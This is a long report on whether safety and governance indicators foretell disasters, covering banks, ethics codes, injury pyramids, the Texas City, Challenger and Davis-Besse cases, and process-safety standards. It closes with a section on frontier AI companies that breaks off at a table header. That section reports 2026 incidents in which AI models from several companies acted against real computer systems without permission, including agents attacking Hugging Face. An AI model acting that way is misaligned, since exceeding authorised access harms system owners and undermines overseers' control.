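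Banks with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had smaller losses on their worst days in 2007 and 2008. They also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns. An earlier draft, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), reported that these banks had held fewer private-label mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds backed by home loans without a government guarantee. From 1995 to 2010, a higher index in one year was also associated with smaller worst-day losses in the next, even when the researchers compared each bank only with itself at other times.

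By 2008 all of the banks had a chief risk officer, up from 40 percent in 1994, so having one would have been a poor predictor of failure. The officer's rank and pay varied far more. Even in 2009, the chief risk officer was among the five best-paid executives at only 43.5 percent of the banks.

Ellul and Yerramilli considered whether banks appoint risk managers without real power merely to satisfy their supervisors, a form of ceremonial compliance. If so, the index should have had no connection with losses. They did find a connection, which is evidence that risk officers with standing were not merely ceremonial.

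It is less clear that the officers caused the smaller losses. A cautious bank might both take fewer risks and give its risk officer a high rank, and some of the evidence fits that account. Banks hit hard by the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions in the years afterwards and did not strengthen them more than other banks did, which suggests a lasting difference in culture. After further tests, the researchers concluded that changes in banks' appetite for risk could not entirely explain their results, but they accepted that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

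This doubt matters little to an outsider who only wants to know which bank is safer, because a powerful risk officer is a useful sign whether that person restrains the traders or merely reflects a careful bank. But it matters a great deal to a regulator who wants to make banks safer by requiring them to promote their risk officers. If banks give risk officers power because they are already cautious, a reckless bank could comply with the rule and stay reckless, and the sign would then no longer help outsiders either.

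The index was also hard to interpret on its own. Banks in the top half of the index had smaller worst-day losses than those in the bottom half, but the simple correlation between the index and the next year's losses was indistinguishable from zero. Larger banks and those with big derivatives businesses tended to have stronger risk functions, so an analyst had to account for a bank's size and activities. Ellul and Yerramilli chose their banks by size at the end of 2007, so their figures for earlier years leave out banks that had failed or merged by then.

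The two studies differ too much to compare boards directly with risk officers, since one covered banks worldwide and the other only American ones. In the American sample, banks with more independent boards also tended to have stronger risk functions. Still, the measures that did well in both studies dealt with a bank's exposure to large losses or the standing of the people responsible for limiting it.

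### Whether a code changes behaviour

An ethics code might improve conduct inside a company even if it cannot help outsiders predict which companies will fail. In *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (2008), Kaptein and Schwartz reviewed 79 empirical studies of whether codes are effective. Thirty-five percent found that they were, 16 percent found a weak positive relationship, 33 percent found no significant relationship, and 14 percent had mixed results. One study found that codes could be counterproductive.

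About half the studies were favourable, but this count gives a careful experiment and a poor survey the same weight. In 61 percent of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions. One researcher asked 490 Canadian corporations whether their code affected profit. Only 100 answered, and 68 of those thought the effect was positive. Managers who have paid for a code have some reason to think well of it, and those who replied may think better of it than those who did not.

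Comparisons that relied less on opinion also disagreed. In one of only five laboratory experiments, 165 business students played managers deciding whether to pay kickbacks. Those who had received a letter from the company's president supporting ethical behaviour acted more ethically than those whose letter did not mention it. But the students had just read the letter, whereas an employee may not have looked at the company's code for years. In Norway, a researcher gave hypothetical dilemmas to employees of companies with and without codes and found no difference between the two groups' answers.

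Kaptein and Schwartz attributed much of the disagreement among studies to differences in method and in how researchers defined a code or success. Their review partly supports Krawiec's doubts about compliance programmes, since a third of the studies found no effect, but it does not support the stronger claim that codes are only for show.

A later study, *Toward Effective Codes* (Kaptein, 2011), examined whether companies had a code, its content, how often and how well they communicated it, and whether senior and local managers made it part of the organisation's work. Together, these factors explained 32 percent of the variation in observed unethical behaviour. Having a code explained very little on its own, and in some circumstances codes increased unethical behaviour.

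In Kaptein's study, as in the research on risk officers, the existence of the arrangement mattered less than how seriously the company's leaders treated it. But outsiders can learn from a bank's filings whether its risk officer is among the five best-paid executives, while they can rarely find out how a local manager talks about the code. Kaptein's study also measured misconduct that people had observed, so hidden misconduct, such as the undisclosed stakes that some of Enron's finance staff held in Fastow's partnerships, would not have counted until somebody noticed it.

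## Why do good routine records say little about rare disasters?

An injury rate is more closely related to physical danger than an ethics code is, and safety managers have long had a theory of why it should predict disasters. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, set out the theory in 1931. He analysed about 50,000 incidents, according to *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018), and concluded that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 hurt nobody. Textbooks draw this as a triangle or pyramid, with the rare, severe accidents at the top.

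The ratio in Heinrich's triangle describes accidents that had already happened, but many managers took it as a forecast. If the ratio is fixed, a site that halves its minor injuries will also halve its major ones. In Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation*, Taubitz, a former global safety director of General Motors, recalls noticing in the late 1980s that the hazards that killed workers had nothing to do with sprains and strains. When he and his colleagues told senior managers, the triangle was "a huge barrier", because the managers believed that driving minor injuries almost to zero would eliminate deaths. Bruyere, who later joined the first remedial team at Texas City, had focused on days without a lost-time injury and assumed that an explosion like the one there could never happen at BP.

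### Shared causes and separate ones

Routine safety records are a good guide to disaster risk when small and large accidents have the same causes, so that one safeguard prevents both. Rock that falls from a mine roof may land on nobody, break a miner's arm or kill him, depending on where he is standing. Better roof supports make all three outcomes less likely.

A low injury rate is a poor guide to the risk of disaster when small accidents come from one hazard and large ones from another. A hypothetical refinery has 100 injuries a year, 90 from falls and cuts and 10 from leaks of hot or flammable material, and only the leaks could lead to an explosion. Managers run a campaign that halves the falls and cuts, while neglected maintenance doubles the leaks. Total injuries drop by 35 percent, to 65 a year, even though the risk of an explosion has roughly doubled.

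In *Thinking about process safety indicators* (2009), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins notes that Esso's gas plant at Longford, Australia, had an excellent lost-time injury rate before its 1998 explosion but was managing its major hazards poorly. He adds that nobody in the airline industry would judge air safety by an airline's lost-time injuries. Managers at the aircraft manufacturer Boeing, however, gave their directors such figures.

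Trevor Kletz, a chemist at the British company ICI, had seen the problem decades earlier. He recalled that when he moved into production in 1952, managers watched the lost-time accident rate closely but did not think safety needed systematic study by experienced engineers. ICI then built plants that ran at higher temperatures and pressures and held more hazardous chemicals. Serious fires followed in 1965, 1966 and 1967, according to SCI's *Safety first* (2016). The company made Kletz a technical safety adviser in 1968, after the fatal accident rate had worsened for ten years, by his account in *Safety Newsletter Introduction*. The new plants needed people who understood the chemistry and the equipment, and managers could not meet that need by watching the everyday accident rate.

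A pyramid can still be useful if all its levels cover the same kind of hazard. In a paper for the CSB, Hopkins describes an American industry standard that uses a separate pyramid for process safety, with leaks that have serious consequences at the top.

### Tests on airlines, chemical plants and mines

In Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000), Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang tested whether airlines' non-fatal events predict fatal ones. For each major American jet airline, they compared the rate of non-fatal incidents and accidents from January 1990 to March 1996 with the death risk, meaning the chance that a passenger who picks a flight at random will die on it. Airlines with more non-fatal events had, if anything, a slightly lower death risk, with a correlation of −0.10 for incidents and −0.34 for serious non-fatal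 accidents. Barnett and Wang also noted that reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while passengers' death risk fell to a third of its earlier level.

Barnett and Wang's other results make the comparison less decisive. From 1987 to 1996 the large national airlines had only 15 accidents that killed passengers in 44.7 million flights. USAir's death risk was about five times that of the others, but in the previous decade it had been about a fifth of theirs. They calculated that even if all the airlines were equally safe, there was an 11 percent chance that the unluckiest would do as badly as USAir did. If the airlines' real risks hardly differed, no indicator could have picked out the ones that would crash. The study is therefore good evidence against ranking airlines by their incident rates, but it does not prove that incidents are unrelated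 to danger.

Chemical plants differ much more from one another. In *Linking OII and RMP data*, Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2008) matched the chemical accidents that American plants reported to the Environmental Protection Agency for 1996 to 2000 with the injuries and illnesses they reported to OSHA. Of the 1,086 plants in the sample, 95 had a chemical accident that injured someone, and 53 had a chemical accident that killed someone, did at least $100,000 of damage, harmed the environment or forced people to evacuate or shelter.

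The 53 plants with the worst chemical accidents averaged 2.62 injuries per 100 workers a year, against 3.46 at plants without such an accident. But Elliott and colleagues pointed out that poultry processors have many injuries and few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have the reverse. When they allowed for the quantity and danger of the chemicals on site, they found no statistically significant link between injury rates and chemical accidents in either direction. They concluded that the data did not support the idea that a low injury rate means a low risk of chemical accidents.

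The sample had so few accidents that the study could have missed a modest link between injury rates and chemical accidents. But the injury and accident figures covered the same years, so a chemical accident that hurt workers could have raised a plant's injury rate, which should have made a link easier to find.

The best evidence for Heinrich's theory comes from Yorio and Moore, who followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's incidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. In 668 cases, a mine had at least one death in a year.

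| Each additional event in one year | Odds of a death the next year multiplied by | After allowing for hours worked and the other events |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Injury that needed only medical treatment | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable event that hurt nobody | 1.08 | 1.02 |

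The middle column mostly reflects size, because bigger mines have more incidents of every kind, including deaths. Once Yorio and Moore allowed for hours worked, the ordinary injuries that make up most of a recordable injury rate barely predicted deaths, but disabling injuries and events that hurt nobody still did. About three-quarters of the events that hurt nobody were unplanned falls of rock from roofs or working faces, which could easily have killed someone and also caused some of the deaths.

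Yorio and Moore concluded that reducing lesser incidents should lower the chance of a death by an unknown amount, and that there was no fixed ratio between lesser incidents and deaths. A follow-up on American mines, *Heinrich Revisited* (2020), also found, with significant caveats, that less severe incidents could predict deaths in a later year. Both studies concern deaths in general. Very few of the fatal years in the 2018 study involved more than one death, and the researchers counted a year with a single death the same as one with a mass-casualty explosion. The two studies therefore support the pyramid better for routine risk than for catastrophic risk.

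### What ten clean years can prove

A company might set injuries aside and point out that it has never had a disaster. If the chance of a disaster is $p$ each year, and each year is independent of the others, the chance of $n$ years without one is

$$(1-p)^n$$

| Yearly chance of disaster | Chance of 10 clean years | Chance of 100 clean years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.0 percent | 90.5 percent |
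| 1 in 100 | 90.4 percent | 36.6 percent |
| 1 in 20 | 59.9 percent | 0.6 percent |

Ten years without a disaster is very weak evidence that a plant is safe, because even a relatively dangerous plant will probably go that long without one. Suppose an inspector thinks a plant is equally likely to have a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of disaster. Ten clean years should raise her confidence that it is the safer kind from 50 percent to about 52 percent, and she would need about 325 clean years to reach 95 percent. A disaster during the ten years would be much stronger evidence, raising her confidence that the plant is the more dangerous kind to about 91 percent.

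The inspector may have no particular figures in mind and ask only how dangerous a plant with ten clean years could be. The usual method is to find the yearly chance at which a clean decade would happen only one time in 20:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 0.26$$

If a firm goes ten years without a disaster, that record shows with 95 percent confidence only that its yearly chance of one is below about 26 percent. Showing that the chance is below 1 in 100 would take 299 years without a disaster, which is longer than any refinery has existed.

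Accident-based scores also swing widely because fatal accidents are rare. In 1997 the Air Travelers Association gave airlines letter grades based on fatal accidents per departure. Barnett and Wang calculated that an airline with 200,000 departures and no fatal accidents would score 100, an A. One accident that killed a single passenger would cut the score to 50, an F.

Pooling records from similar plants makes the risk of a rare disaster easier to estimate. A hundred plants have 1,000 plant-years in a decade, so an inspector would expect about one disaster if the yearly chance at each were 1 in 1,000 and about ten if it were 1 in 100. Hopkins calls this a "zoom effect", since a regulator can judge a whole industry's safety by its death rate, while one site may go many years without a death. But a pooled rate is an average, so a regulator may learn from it that refineries in general need attention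 without learning which one is about to explode.

### When people gain from a low number

Injury counts become less informative when people have a reason to keep them down. A manager whose bonus depends on the injury rate, as at Texas City, can earn it by preventing injuries, but also by having a doctor treat a cut as first aid, which does not count, or by letting crews know that they will lose their own bonus if they report an injury. Hiding injuries often costs less than preventing them. Near misses are even easier to hide because nobody needs treatment, so reports of them may be the first to disappear at a site under pressure. In the mining data, near misses were among the few events that predicted deaths.

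Evidence from American construction suggests that suppressed injury reports can make more dangerous places look safer. In *Measuring Workplace Risks across States*, Mendeloff and Gray (2020) compared construction injury and death rates in 24 states from 1996 to 2014. The injury rates came from employers' reports of injuries serious enough to keep workers off their normal duties, and the death rates came from a federal count that most observers consider accurate. States with lower reported injury rates tended to have higher death rates (a correlation of −0.37). Construction employers in Georgia reported half the injury rate of those in Wisconsin, but Georgia's death rate was 2.5 times as high.

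The correlation between death and injury rates was negative, but it should have been near zero if deaths and injuries simply had different causes. Mendeloff and Gray also left out traffic accidents and violence, which cause many deaths but few injuries, and found an even stronger negative correlation among specialty contractors alone. They think employers in some states are more likely to suppress reports and are often less committed to safety. Compensation rules also affect reporting. Reported injury rates are 30 to 40 percent lower where injured workers must wait seven days for benefits than where they wait three.

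The study compared states, so it isn't direct evidence about managers' bonuses, but it does show how relying on reported injuries can mislead people. In 1999 opponents of a proposed law requiring firms to have safety programmes pointed out that California, Washington and Oregon, which already required them, had above-average rates of lost workdays. But all three states had death rates well below the national average. RAND's *States with Low Workplace Nonfatal Injury Rates Have High Fatality Rates* (2012), which announced an earlier version of the finding, compares injury reporting to the reporting of medical errors in hospitals, where more reports often mean more honesty and more chances to learn.

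An injury target can also do harm when injuries are reported honestly. Elliott and colleagues note that fewer injuries soon lower a company's bill for workers' compensation, while the savings from avoiding a chemical accident are uncertain and may take years to appear. A manager with a limited budget and an injury target therefore has two reasons to spend the money on preventing injuries. The injury rate then improves because fewer workers are hurt, but it becomes a worse guide to the hazards that the money would otherwise have been spent on controlling.

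### How a deviation comes to seem normal

A record can also mislead the people who keep it, without anyone hiding anything. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber rings meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, traces how engineers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had judged that joint over the years.

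The design did not allow for any damage to the rings. When engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they studied it, decided that the joint still had enough margin and kept flying. Later flights came back with more damage. Each time, the engineers could compare it with what earlier flights had survived, and they gradually accepted damage as normal. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". In her account, the people involved mostly followed NASA's own procedures and did not knowingly gamble with the crew's lives.

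A dangerous practice can be repeated many times without an accident. The liquid in the Texas City tower had risen above the gauge's range in 15 of 19 startups before the explosion. If each of those 15 startups had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, a figure chosen only for illustration, the chance of getting through all of them unharmed would have been 0.95 to the power of 15, or about 46 percent. Operators could easily have seen 15 harmless startups as proof that the practice was safe, even at that level of risk, which no company would accept.

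Once staff treat a deviation as normal, they stop recording it as a warning. At Texas City, Amoco and BP did not investigate most of the blowdown system's earlier incidents as safety incidents, so a count of investigated near misses would have been misleadingly low.

Vaughan's account fits some people at NASA and Thiokol better than others. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his managers in a July 1985 memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe. The night before the disaster, Thiokol's engineers advised against launching because of the cold, but their managers reversed the advice after NASA officials challenged it. Boisjoly did not see the damage as normal, so power and schedule pressure probably explain part of the decision. Challenger is also a single case, which Vaughan reconstructed knowing how it ended, so it cannot show how often tolerating such damage is fatal.

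### When a bad record is a warning

A safety manager could still argue that a bad routine record is a warning sign, because a plant that doesn't maintain its ladders may not maintain its relief valves either. On this view, a low injury rate is necessary for process safety but not sufficient.

Elliott and colleagues tested this version and found what they called marginal support. Plants with more than ten injuries per 100 workers a year, about three times the average, seemed more likely to have a chemical accident that injured someone, but the result was not statistically significant. The pattern was similar among food processors alone and chemical manufacturers alone. The mining study gives firmer support where the injuries are severe. After allowing for hours worked, mines whose workers lost more than 100 days to injury in a year had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the next year, compared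 with mines that lost none. Mines that lost 16 days or fewer were no more likely to have a death than those that lost none.

Honest reporting can make a safer workplace's injury rate look worse. Wisconsin's builders reported twice as many injuries as Georgia's but had far fewer deaths, so an inspector who treated every high rate as a bad sign would have gone to the wrong state. A high rate is a more reliable warning when the injuries are too severe to hide, or when the sites being compared do similar work and have the same reasons to report.

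Before Texas City, OSHA's inspection policy started with workplaces that had high injury rates. That was a reasonable way to find places where people were getting hurt, but it was a mistake to treat a low rate as a reason to pass over a refinery.

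## Which measures gave warning in hazardous industries?

To get early warning of an explosion, a plant's managers have to monitor whatever is preventing one, such as alarms, valves and the skill of operators. After the accidents at BP's Grangemouth refinery in 2000, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) worked with the Chemical Industries Association, a trade body, on a guide to choosing such measures, *Developing process safety indicators* (HSE, 2006, catalogue number HSG254).

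### Two measures for each safeguard

Most safeguards deteriorate over time, and HSE noted that major accidents often surprise senior managers who sincerely believed their safeguards were working. Audits may be too infrequent to catch a rapid decline, and auditors may check only that a company has the right system, not whether it works.

To choose indicators, a company works through these steps:

1. List the ways a major accident could happen and the immediate causes of each, such as corrosion or overfilling.
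2. List the safeguards against each cause.
3. State what each safeguard should achieve, and choose a lagging indicator that records its failures.
4. Pick out the parts of the safeguard that must work every time or that tend to deteriorate, and choose leading indicators of whether staff are keeping them in order.
5. Decide how far each leading indicator may slip before senior managers must hear about it.

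The company then has to investigate every failure and every slip beyond the limit, and review the whole set every few years.

Unlike an accident count, a lagging indicator of this kind includes safeguard failures that cause no leak or injury, such as an alarm that stays silent during a test. These failures happen often enough for managers to learn from them. In its worked example, HSE rejected a count of fires started by faulty electrical equipment because those fires should be too rare for the count to be of much use.

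The management team, not the person who runs the activity, should set the limit in the last step. HSE's reason was that managers need to decide when to step in. This also stops a maintenance supervisor with a backlog from choosing a limit that the backlog does not breach.

### Overfilling a tank

HSE's guide uses the example of a storage site with 160 tanks that receives liquids such as petrol and methanol by ship. Operators might overfill a tank because a gauge fails, they send liquid to the wrong tank, or ship and shore staff misunderstand each other. HSE listed four safeguards against overfilling and chose indicators for each.

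| Safeguard | Lagging: has it failed? | Leading: is the site maintaining it? |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments and alarms | Number that fail, in use or in a test | Share of tests, and share of repairs, completed on schedule |
| Staff competence | Transfers that go wrong because staff lacked knowledge or experience | Share of transfer staff with the required competence |
| Operating procedures | Transfers that go wrong because instructions were wrong or unclear | Share of procedures reviewed on time |
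| Communication | Transfers that go wrong because communication broke down | Share of transfers authorised before they start, and share of checks done afterwards |

HSE considered counting the tanks that operators overfilled because of a faulty gauge or alarm. It preferred to count all instrument and alarm failures, including the many harmless ones.

The two kinds of indicator are most useful when they give different results. Suppose the site schedules 100 alarm tests in a month and completes 98 of them on time, but 12 alarms fail. The leading indicator is excellent, but the lagging one is very poor. HSE interprets this pattern to mean that staff are carrying out the safeguard as planned but the plan does not work. The alarms might be wearing out faster than the test schedule allows for.

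The opposite pattern, in which staff fall behind on tests but few alarms fail, is harder to interpret. HSE suggested that the leading indicator probably has too little to do with what keeps the safeguard working. But tests that are never done cannot reveal faulty alarms, and a neglected safeguard may keep working for a while. A company that drops the indicator at that point may lose an accurate warning.

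A table like this one would have shown several of the failures at Texas City, including the dead alarm, the unusable sight glass and the poor handover between shifts. It might not have shown the faulty level gauge. A measure of repairs completed on schedule would have shown a problem only if the deadline fell before the startup, and anyone who can move the deadline can keep a repair from being counted as late.

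HSE's evidence for the method was modest. Companies that had adopted process-safety indicators told the regulator they had more confidence in their controls and had saved money by no longer collecting irrelevant data, but HSE did not compare accidents at plants with and without the indicators.

### The American standard and its four tiers

The CSB concluded after Texas City that the U.S. refining industry had no standard indicators of process safety. In March 2007 it asked the United Steelworkers union and the American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, to write a standard together. API published the first edition of Recommended Practice 754 (RP 754) in April 2010.

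Industry had most of the influence over the standard. The union took part in 10 of 11 meetings and calls in 2008 and 2009 but later withdrew from the committee, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023). The CSB had also wanted regulators, environmental groups and independent scientists to help write it. API invited a wide range of people, but those groups were missing from the committee. The CSB therefore closed its recommendation as an "acceptable alternative" 15 years after making it, according to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022).

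API's *Process Safety Performance Indicators for the Refining and Petrochemical Industries* (2nd ed., 2016) sorts indicators into four tiers.

| Tier | Name | Example | Suitable for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process safety event | A large release of flammable liquid | Public reporting |
| 2 | Process safety event | A smaller release | Public reporting |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | A relief valve has to open to protect a vessel | Internal use |
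| 4 | Operating discipline and management system performance | Overdue inspections | Internal use |

Companies that follow the standard must develop and use indicators at all four tiers, as Keim stressed in testimony for API. Tiers 1 and 2 have the same definitions everywhere so that outsiders can compare companies. Each site chooses its own Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators, because a plant that blends liquids needs different safeguards from one that runs violent chemical reactions.

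According to API (2026), the fourth edition, published in August 2026, keeps the four tiers, refines how companies should assess fires, explosions and releases that do not ignite, and adjusts the Tier 1 and Tier 2 damage thresholds for inflation. The adjustment is sensible because otherwise smaller and smaller fires would qualify as prices rose. But a drop in reported events after 2026 could come partly from the new thresholds.

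An outsider can expect to see only the top two tiers, which are lagging indicators because they count releases that have already happened. They are much better signs of process safety than an injury rate, but the earlier warnings stay inside the company.

API also surveys process-safety events across the industry each year. The survey's totals are less affected by chance than one company's figures, because a company that averages two independent Tier 1 events a year will still have none in about one year in seven.

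### Do small events predict large ones?

RP 754 is based on the idea that problems in the lower tiers precede problems in the upper ones. This is more plausible than the same claim about injuries, but it still needs checking. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS) workshop *Process Safety Metrics* teaches companies to test their Tier 3 and Tier 4 indicators for "leading value", which means companies cannot take that value for granted.

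A single refinery that has a Tier 1 event every few years would need decades of records to learn whether overdue inspections come before these events. Pooling records from many refineries would solve this, but they would have to count overdue inspections in the same way. The standard lets each site define its own indicators, which makes the lower tiers useful to plant managers but hard for anyone else to check.

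The mining research is the closest evidence. It supports counting near misses that involve the hazard in question, but it does not show that a refinery's Tier 4 figures predict its explosions.

### Davis-Besse

The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio suggests that better indicators are not enough. Its regulator already used figures on safety equipment and leaks, and the plant's ratings were all satisfactory while acid was eating through the lid of its reactor.

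In April 2000 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American nuclear plants, began rating their performance by colour, from green for acceptable through white and yellow to red. It based the ratings on its own inspections and on figures from plant owners, such as how often important systems were out of action and how much cooling water leaked from the reactor. The Davis-Besse plant received only green ratings until 2002, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, the GAO.

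In March 2002 the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, found a hole the size of a pineapple in the reactor's steel lid, which was more than six inches thick. Only a stainless-steel lining less than a third of an inch thick remained there, and it had bulged and begun to crack. The lining was not designed to hold the reactor's pressure. If it had burst, cooling water would have escaped, and if the backup systems had then failed, the core would probably have melted. Nobody was harmed, but the plant stayed shut for two years, and the shutdown and repairs cost FirstEnergy about $640 million.

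The cooling water contained boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. Metal tubes that pass through the lid had cracked, and water seeped out and left acid on the steel, probably for several years.

NRC had an indicator for leaks. Plants could lose no more than 1 gallon a minute from sources they had not identified. Davis-Besse lost about 0.06 gallons a minute or less until mid-1998, when the rate rose to as much as 0.8. FirstEnergy traced most of this to a relief valve and fixed it in 1999, but the rate then stayed between 0.15 and 0.25, or about two and a half to four times its old level. NRC knew about the increase but did not pursue it, because the rate was far below the limit.

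The limit on a plant's overall leak rate was badly suited to catching corrosion from leaking acid. According to NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, tests had indicated that the acid could eat away about four inches of steel a year while leaking too slowly for a plant's instruments to measure directly. NRC banned any leak through the reactor vessel itself, but plant staff could not tell from the overall leak rate whether the source was a cracked tube in the lid or a dripping valve.

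Other signs were more specific, and NRC's inspectors at the plant knew about most of them:

- Staff had seldom needed to clean the air coolers in the reactor building before 1998. Between late 1998 and May 2001 they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times.
- Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, at times needed changing every day.
- From May 1999 the filters also collected rust. A laboratory concluded that it probably came from "a very small steam leak".
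- In 2000 a FirstEnergy official, by his own account, showed an NRC inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the lid. The inspector did not recall them and said he would not have thought them significant at the time.

FirstEnergy responded by making the cleaning routine, much as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged seals. Its staff kept blaming joints above the lid for the acid, even though they had inspected those joints in 1999 and found no leaks.

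The new rating system made the problem harder to see. NRC's inspection reports had described the leaks and rust at Davis-Besse in 1999. From 2000, inspectors could include only issues of more than minor significance, and the leak rate was within the limit, so their reports stopped mentioning the leaks and rust. NRC also inspected the plant less because it regarded it as a "good performer". OSHA's reliance on injury rates similarly led to fewer inspections of refineries. NRC's regional office was short of staff and concentrated on plants with worse records.

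The NRC's own task force concluded in 2002 that the damage was preventable. Each sign alone gave little insight into the state of the lid, and nobody at the agency put them together. Some allowance for hindsight is fair, because a plant's owner typically writes several hundred problem reports a month and an inspector can follow up only a few. NRC (2004) objected that a draft of the congressional auditors' report did not give a balanced account of the agency's actions.

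The warning that led to the discovery came from other plants. By the end of November 2001, inspections had found cracks in the same kind of tube at every other reactor built by Davis-Besse's manufacturer. The NRC had asked owners to inspect for them by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a shutdown already planned for the end of March. The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the plant, and the two sides agreed on a mid-February shutdown. While workers were repairing one of the cracked tubes, it tipped sideways, and they examined the steel around it.

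GAO found that NRC had underestimated the risk of the delay, and that even this low estimate exceeded the level NRC generally accepted. NRC took more than a year to explain in writing why it had allowed the delay.

Unlike the injury rate at Texas City, which covered a different hazard, the leak rate at Davis-Besse concerned the right part of the plant. But the NRC set one fixed limit and paid little attention to a large change below it. A rule that also flagged any lasting rise above a plant's normal level would have caught Davis-Besse in 1999. It might also have flagged many plants with harmless leaks, and nobody has shown how many.

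NRC's ratings also did not measure how seriously a plant's managers took safety. After the discovery, the agency found that FirstEnergy had put production ahead of safety and, mainly because of cost, had for more than a decade delayed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, NRC had been reluctant to include such matters in its ratings because it considered them the job of a plant's management. It had begun to change this by 2006.

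### When a bad count is a good sign

At Davis-Besse, the people closest to the plant had noticed the acid and the rust, but few others learned of it. A company whose staff speak up can look worse than one whose staff keep quiet. Suppose staff at one firm report 60 of its 100 problems, while staff at another report 30 of its 300. Judged by the number of reports, the second firm would look safer, although it has three times as many problems.

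Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analyzed more than a million internal reports from publicly traded American companies. The records came from NAVEX Global, which runs hotlines and similar systems for employees to report misconduct. Companies with more internal reports later faced fewer lawsuits and government fines.

An executive who treats every report as evidence of wrongdoing would expect the opposite. Reports may let managers fix problems before they reach a court or a regulator. Alternatively, employees may report more at companies that are already well run, because they trust managers to respond. An outsider could treat a high number of reports as a good sign under either explanation, but encouraging more reports would make a company safer only under the first.

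The study's outcomes were legal and financial, so it is only indirect evidence about explosions and crashes. The construction figures from American states, however, show a similar pattern for physical safety. A high count does not prove that anyone responds, and the warning from a manager at Boeing's Renton factory never reached the board.

### Five tests for an indicator

To be useful, an indicator has to measure the right thing and reach someone who can act on it. NRC inspectors saw the acid at Davis-Besse but did not press the matter with people who could have ordered a closer look. Banks whose risk officers had high rank and pay tended to lose less.

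Bonuses tied to a safety measure can tempt managers to improve the figure on paper, but BP's closure rate for process-safety actions fell once it no longer counted towards bonuses. Such bonuses may help, provided that someone with nothing to gain from the figure checks that it is accurate.

The tests in the table are based on a small number of failures, so they still need checking against companies that had no disaster. An indicator can also pass them without anyone acting on it. BP's refinery exploded even though several of the company's indicators passed most of the tests.

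| Test | Why it matters | Signs at BP, Boeing and Enron |
|---|---|---|
| It measures a safeguard against a named disaster | Falls can decrease while the risk of an explosion grows | BP's records of relief-valve tests pass. Its injury rate fails, as do Boeing's admired directors and Enron's code |
| It sometimes gets worse | Davis-Besse stayed green while its lid corroded | BP's closure rate for process-safety actions passes |
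| It reaches someone able to stop work | Inspectors at Davis-Besse did not pass on all they knew | The Telos survey passes, because BP's refining vice presidents saw it. The Renton manager's warning passes only in part |
| People who are not paid on it check it | Anyone whose bonus depends on a figure has a reason to improve it on paper | The Telos survey passes. BP's injury rate fails |
| Ignoring it leaves a record | NRC took more than a year to explain why Davis-Besse could keep running | Boeing's stamping rate passes, because it was in a report to the audit committee. Enron's waivers pass, because they were in the minutes |

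## Which governance indicators did AI companies show before the incidents of 2026?

Frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, could point to more safety arrangements in mid-2026 than Boeing could before the 737 MAX crashes. Some had published rules for dangers that had not yet appeared. Yet that year OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all confirmed incidents in which models acted against real computer systems without permission during testing.

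### What the companies could point to

The most common indicator was a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do when it finds them. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the non-profit SaferAI, noted that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account and build them into reporting requirements.

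Some companies also had bodies responsible for safety. OpenAI's board had a Safety and Security Committee, much as Boeing's board had a safety committee after the crashes. Anthropic had a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and elect some of its directors.

The leading companies published a safety report, often called a system card, with each major model. They also let outsiders, including METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, test models before release. Irregular, a specialist firm, built some of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

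### How outsiders graded them

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on safety twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Institute staff collected the evidence up to 3 June from public documents and a survey, which five of the companies returned. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) covered the results on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

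The table leaves out two of the six domains, current harms and information sharing. The other four cover:

- **Risk assessment:** how thoroughly a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, and whether outsiders test them too
- **Safety frameworks:** the quality of the published policy
- **Existential safety:** plans and research for controlling very advanced AI, and monitoring of models in internal use
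- **Governance:** legal structure and protection for whistleblowers

| Company | Overall (December 2025) | Overall (July 2026) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Confirmed test incident in 2026 |
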